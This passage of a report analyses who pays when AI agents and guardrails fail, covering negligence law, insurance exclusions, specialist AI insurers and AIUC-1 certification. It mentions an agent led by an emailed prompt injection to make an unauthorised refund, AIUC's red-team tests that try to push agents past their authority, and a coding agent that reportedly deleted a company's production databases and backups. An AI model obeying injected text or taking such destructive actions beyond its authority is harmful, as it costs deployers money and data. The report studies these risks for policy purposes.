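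US states divide liability differently. In Florida, each defendant generally owes only its own share. In Texas, a defendant is jointly liable only if it bears more than half the fault, so the photo company could owe the whole amount but the vendor only its quarter. Some states let a jury assign part of the fault to the attacker, who will probably never pay, and the third row shows how much the victims can lose as a result.

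### Does buying a guardrail show reasonable care?

A deployer accused of negligence would point to its guardrail. The purchase shows that it knew about the risk and spent money to reduce it, and if most similar companies have a guardrail, going without one may look careless. But following common practice isn't a complete defence. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few other owners supplied them.

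The US District Court for the District of Maryland also described a more useful test, from an FTC case against the hotel company Wyndham. It compares the likelihood and size of the harm to consumers with the cost of better security. Suppose the photo company could add an approval step for €4,000 a year, which would reduce the yearly chance of the €200,000 loss from 5% to 1%. The step would prevent an average of €8,000 in losses a year, so leaving it out looks careless. If a second filter then cost €100,000 and reduced the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent an average of only €1,000 in losses a year, and few judges would blame the company for not buying it.

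By this test, a guardrail is poor evidence of care if the deployer neglected a cheaper and more effective precaution. The deployer will also be in a stronger position if, after buying the guardrail, it tested the filter on its own traffic, wrote down why it chose the threshold, and assigned someone to read the alarms.

A guardrail's logs can be used as evidence against the company that deploys it. If the filter flagged the caption and nobody looked, the log proves that the company had a warning. A claimant's lawyer will need to show the court only that one alarm, which seems harsh if the filter also produces 5,000 false alarms a day. Deployers might be tempted to keep fewer logs, but that would be risky in the EU. A court there can presume a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and without logs the company would also struggle to show that a supplier was at fault.

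Under the product liability directive, the company is liable if the photo service was less safe than people were entitled to expect, even if it chose its guardrail with great care. Careful purchasing therefore does little to protect the company, and the guardrail helps mainly by stopping attacks.

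## Can insurance and certification fill the gap?

Insurance can cover part of the loss that suppliers' contracts leave with a deployer. But most ordinary policies were written before AI agents existed, and since 2025 some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Specialist insurers now sell cover for AI failures, often after testing the customer's system. Selling this cover gives them a reason to learn which protections work. No published figures appear to show that the systems they test or certify suffer fewer losses.

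### Which ordinary policies might pay?

| Policy | What it normally covers | Why it might not pay for an agent's mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Ransomware, data breaches, system recovery and lost business | Nobody broke in |
| Crime | Money lost to theft or fraud | The wording may require that the thief deceived an employee |
| Professional liability | Clients' claims over faulty services or software | The company had promised its client more than the law required |
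| General liability | Claims for injury, damaged property and wrongs such as libel | The victim lost only money or data |

Most cyber policies are written for losses that start with a security event, such as a break-in. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that an agent can cause a loss without one, by using access its owner gave it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the software company PocketOS's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) points out that, with no attacker involved, a cyber policy might not apply.

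The attacker in the kettle case only sent an email. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt injection as an example of unclear cover, because an insurer could dispute whether it counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. The study compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and calls a policy "silent" on a threat if it neither clearly covers nor excludes it. It records what insurers state publicly, not what they would pay. Leung and colleagues expect that a stricter standard of evidence would have shown substantially less cover.

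Professional liability policies can leave a different gap. Armilla, which sells AI insurance, advises companies to ask whether their policy excludes liabilities they accepted by contract. If it does, the payroll company that promised to pay a bank up to $3 million if data leaked might be insured for careless work but not for the full amount it promised.

### What have insurers excluded since 2025?

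The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard wording for much of the US market. In 2025 it filed new general liability forms in many states, including exclusions for generative AI, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them:

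| Form | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The exclusions could apply widely. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that US courts often read broadly. It defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model clearly fits this definition. A filter that only scores messages may not, although an insurer could argue that a score is a response.

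An exclusion applies only if the insurer adds it to the policy. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, didn't know how many insurers were doing so. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly, though some might charge extra for AI risks instead.

In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It excludes claims over any use or development of AI, and even over a failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. This could affect a guardrail's buyers as well as its maker, because a startup with such an exclusion in its policy would have to pay customers' claims itself and might not have enough money even for claims below its liability cap.

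Cyber insurers have mostly taken the opposite approach. According to Salangsang, leading ones now state that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. But they often set a low limit for AI claims, such as $500,000 in a policy that otherwise pays up to $5 million. Under that limit, the deployer with the $5 million data leak could collect $500,000 from its insurer and at most $520,000 from its suppliers, and would still bear almost $4 million.

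### Specialised AI policies

| | Armilla | Munich Re's aiSure | AIUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who carries the risk | Lloyd's underwriters, including Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex | Munich Re, in one case with Mosaic | Lloyd's underwriters |
| What triggers payment | Claims over AI errors, harmful output, data leaks or agents' mistakes | A model performing worse than agreed; other versions cover lawsuits | Failures by a certified agent |
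| Published limit | $25 million per company | 15 million euros or dollars through Mosaic | Unclear |
| Role of testing | Each policy includes a certification of the system | Model quality and stability determine the premium | The agent must hold an AIUC-1 certificate |

Armilla (2026) lists "improper tool use" among the agent failures it covers, which sounds like the kettle shop's problem. But the list is mainly claims by other people, so the shop's own £900 loss might not qualify. Armilla also sells a joint arrangement with Chaucer that sets in advance how the cyber, professional and AI policies will divide a loss. This should reduce the risk of each insurer saying another should pay.

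Munich Re's insurance can pay out without anyone being legally at fault. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company selling a fraud detector can guarantee that the detector will catch every fraud, and Munich Re will cover the customer's losses when it misses one. A guardrail vendor could plausibly buy similar cover for a promised miss rate. Buyers could then infer something about a filter's quality from the premium, since Munich Re would charge more to insure a worse one.

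Munich Re estimates future performance from past performance. This may be less reliable for security filters than for models that predict equipment failures, because attackers change their methods to fool a filter. Last year's miss rate may therefore be a poor guide to next year's.

The version of Munich Re's AI insurance sold with the insurer Mosaic covers AI providers for defined performance failures. Mixides (2026) gives the limit in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. The policy leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to a company's other policies, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. If a deployer's filter missed an attack and its agent then leaked customer records, the deployer might therefore still have to claim on its cyber policy.

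### What does an AIUC-1 certificate show?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with certification. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, the voice company ElevenLabs became the first to have a policy based on AIUC's standard, AIUC-1 (ElevenLabs, 2026). The coding platform Lovable followed with a certificate in August. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the insurance covers customers who use a certified agent against the failures the standard is meant to prevent.

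AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC approved, describes a four-to-eight-week process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps in the company's protections and helps fix them. It then tests the agent with prompt injections and other attacks, and checks for false answers, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Finally, the outside auditor examines the evidence, which includes production code, settings and logs, according to Sensiba, another audit firm. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

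AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the international Financial Stability Board in July 2026, uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The auditor would look for a list of approved tools, a transaction limit and a record of tool calls. Testers would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. In the example, human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control. An audit like this would probably have found that the kettle shop had no refund limit, which a test of its filter alone would not have found.

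Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate may cover less than a buyer assumes. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent and tools to submit. Documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society. A buyer therefore needs to check that the audit covered the version it will use, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

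The company seeking the certificate chooses the auditor and, as in most security audits, presumably pays it. An auditor that finds too many faults may lose the next contract. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC has a wider conflict of interest because it writes the standard, approves the auditors, helps customers prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

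AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. This is a better answer than most certifiers could give, but its strength depends on how AIUC and the Lloyd's underwriters share the losses. If the underwriters paid the claims while AIUC mainly earned fees and commission, AIUC could still profit from lenient certification for several years.

In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint certification with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, the widely used report on companies' security controls, so it could provide some of the outside authority that AIUC-1 has lacked.

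It will be hard to show whether certification reduces losses. The first policy is less than a year old. Careful companies are also probably more likely to seek a certificate, so certified companies might have fewer losses even if certification had no effect. A fair comparison would need similar companies with and without certificates, and insurers would have to share their claims data.

### How could an insurer make deployers safer?

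Insurance can also create moral hazard. Suppose a refund limit costs a deployer $10,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 4% to 1%. The limit reduces an uninsured deployer's average losses by $30,000 a year, so the deployer should adopt it. A deployer with full insurance at a fixed price saves nothing by adopting the limit, so it may not do so.

The insurer can counter this by charging $30,000 less to deployers with a refund limit, refusing to insure those without one, or making each deployer pay the first part of any loss. It can also inspect the agent and refuse a claim if the deployer had switched the limit off. But if the deployer already understood the risk, these measures only restore the incentive it had before buying insurance.

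Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when something already distorts the customer's decisions and the insurer is able and willing to correct the distortion. For example, a startup with $200,000 in assets has little reason to prevent a $10 million loss, because it would go bankrupt long before paying it all. If the law makes the startup buy $10 million of cover, the premium reflects the whole loss. Other distortions include overconfidence, competitive pressure and the hope of a government rescue.

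Trout finds that insurance has much less potential to help with small risks and with accidents that harm a company's own customers, because the company already wants to avoid losing business. The £900 refund is an example. Trout works for AIUC, though he says it didn't fund the research, and his conclusion is unfavorable to the market AIUC currently serves. An insurer might still help with everyday risks by telling deployers which guardrails work.

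An insurer would need a lot of claims to learn whether one filter prevents more losses than another. Suppose it has 500 customers with one filter, 2% of whom suffer a loss each year, and 500 with a better filter, 1% of whom do. In the first year it would expect ten losses in the first group and five in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Over four years it would expect 40 and 20, which is fairly convincing, but both vendors would have changed their filters by then. Insurers may learn sooner about simpler protections, such as refund limits, that stay the same from year to year.

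Regulation by insurance can also fail because of the insurers. Trout cites critics who found insurers underpricing policies to win customers, or encouraging them to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer that demands expensive tests may lose business to one that asks for a short questionnaire.

### What if 1,000 customers fail together?

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It charges each customer $12,000 a year, or $12 million in total.

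| | Independent failures | All fail together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Most common outcome | About ten claims | No claims |
| Claims in a once-a-century year | About $18 million | $1 billion |

If the failures are independent, the insurer needs only modest reserves, because claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the customers fail together, the insurer must save every premium for 83 years to pay for one bad year. Salangsang cites an Aon executive who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 connected claims from one AI provider's error.

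Real customers fall between these two cases. They may use different guardrails on the same model, or the same guardrail on different models. An insurer can limit how many of its customers depend on one supplier, but this is hard when a few developers supply most of the models. Spreading customers across several filters also helps less than it seems, because filters tend to miss the same attacks. Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on a few models the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI.

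Some insurers respond by excluding events that hit many customers at once, which keeps the insurers solvent but leaves deployers without cover for the failures they would find hardest to survive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI insurance policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and models of possible catastrophes. Certification could add to the risk of simultaneous losses if everyone relied on the same test. AIUC itself warns that depending on a few certifiers could cause "correlated false confidence".

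### Trout's proposal for model developers

Trout sees the most potential for insurance in covering rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, which deployers have little reason to buy guardrails against. He argues that developers of the most advanced models are racing for market share, tend to be overconfident, and gain only part of the benefit from their own safety research. He proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because it would still be carrying its own risk.

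With a single insurer, no rival could win customers by asking fewer questions. In a mutual, each developer would also help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist that they be careful. But the developers could agree to go easy on one another or use safety rules to keep out new competitors, so a regulator would probably have to supervise the mutual closely.

Trout's case studies cover cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and the history of these risks gives mixed support for his idea. Insurers can impose useful precautions, as many cyber insurers did when they began to require a second login step after ransomware losses rose around 2020. By contrast, ISO introduced an exclusion for viruses in 2006, and many businesses found during the Covid-19 pandemic that their policies didn't cover closure. Many insurers also excluded terrorism after the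 attacks of September 2001, until the US government agreed to share the largest losses.

Nuclear insurance is the closest precedent for the proposal. US law requires reactor operators to carry insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds one operator's coverage, all of them must contribute. But reactors change slowly, and there are decades of engineering data on them. An insurer of AI developers would have to price the risk of disasters that have never happened, caused by models that are replaced every few months.

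### Should approved companies get legal protection?

A different proposal would protect developers from lawsuits if a private verifier approved their safety work. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license the verifiers. An early version gave developers of approved models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year. In an April 2025 paper, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a similar voluntary system that would protect developers from claims over customers' misuse of a model.

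Supporters can argue that private verifiers would update their standards faster than a legislature could, and that developers would know in advance what the law expected of them. The reward might also persuade developers to let outsiders run tests like SecureBio's, with some safeguards switched off. Ohio has offered a comparable bargain since 2018. Companies that follow a recognised security framework get a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches, though they don't need a private verifier's approval.

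Developers may choose the most lenient verifier. Suppose meeting a strict verifier's demands costs a developer $20 million and meeting a lenient one's costs $2 million. If both approvals give the same protection from legal claims, the developer saves $18 million by choosing the lenient verifier. To prevent this, the state would have to identify lenient verifiers and withdraw their licences. That requires a reliable safety test, which the state lacks, just as guardrail buyers do.

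Victims could also lose compensation. If an approved model helped someone injure hospital patients, the patients might be able to sue only the attacker, who might have no money. A weaker form of legal protection would treat approval as evidence of reasonable care, which victims could still challenge in court.

Full protection from liability would undermine regulation by insurance too, because an insurer that never has to pay for a developer's accidents has no reason to inspect its work. US nuclear law avoids this by limiting operators' total liability but requiring them to insure up to the limit. A similar rule for AI would protect approved developers only from claims above a large insured amount, so victims would receive some money and insurers would still have a reason to inspect.
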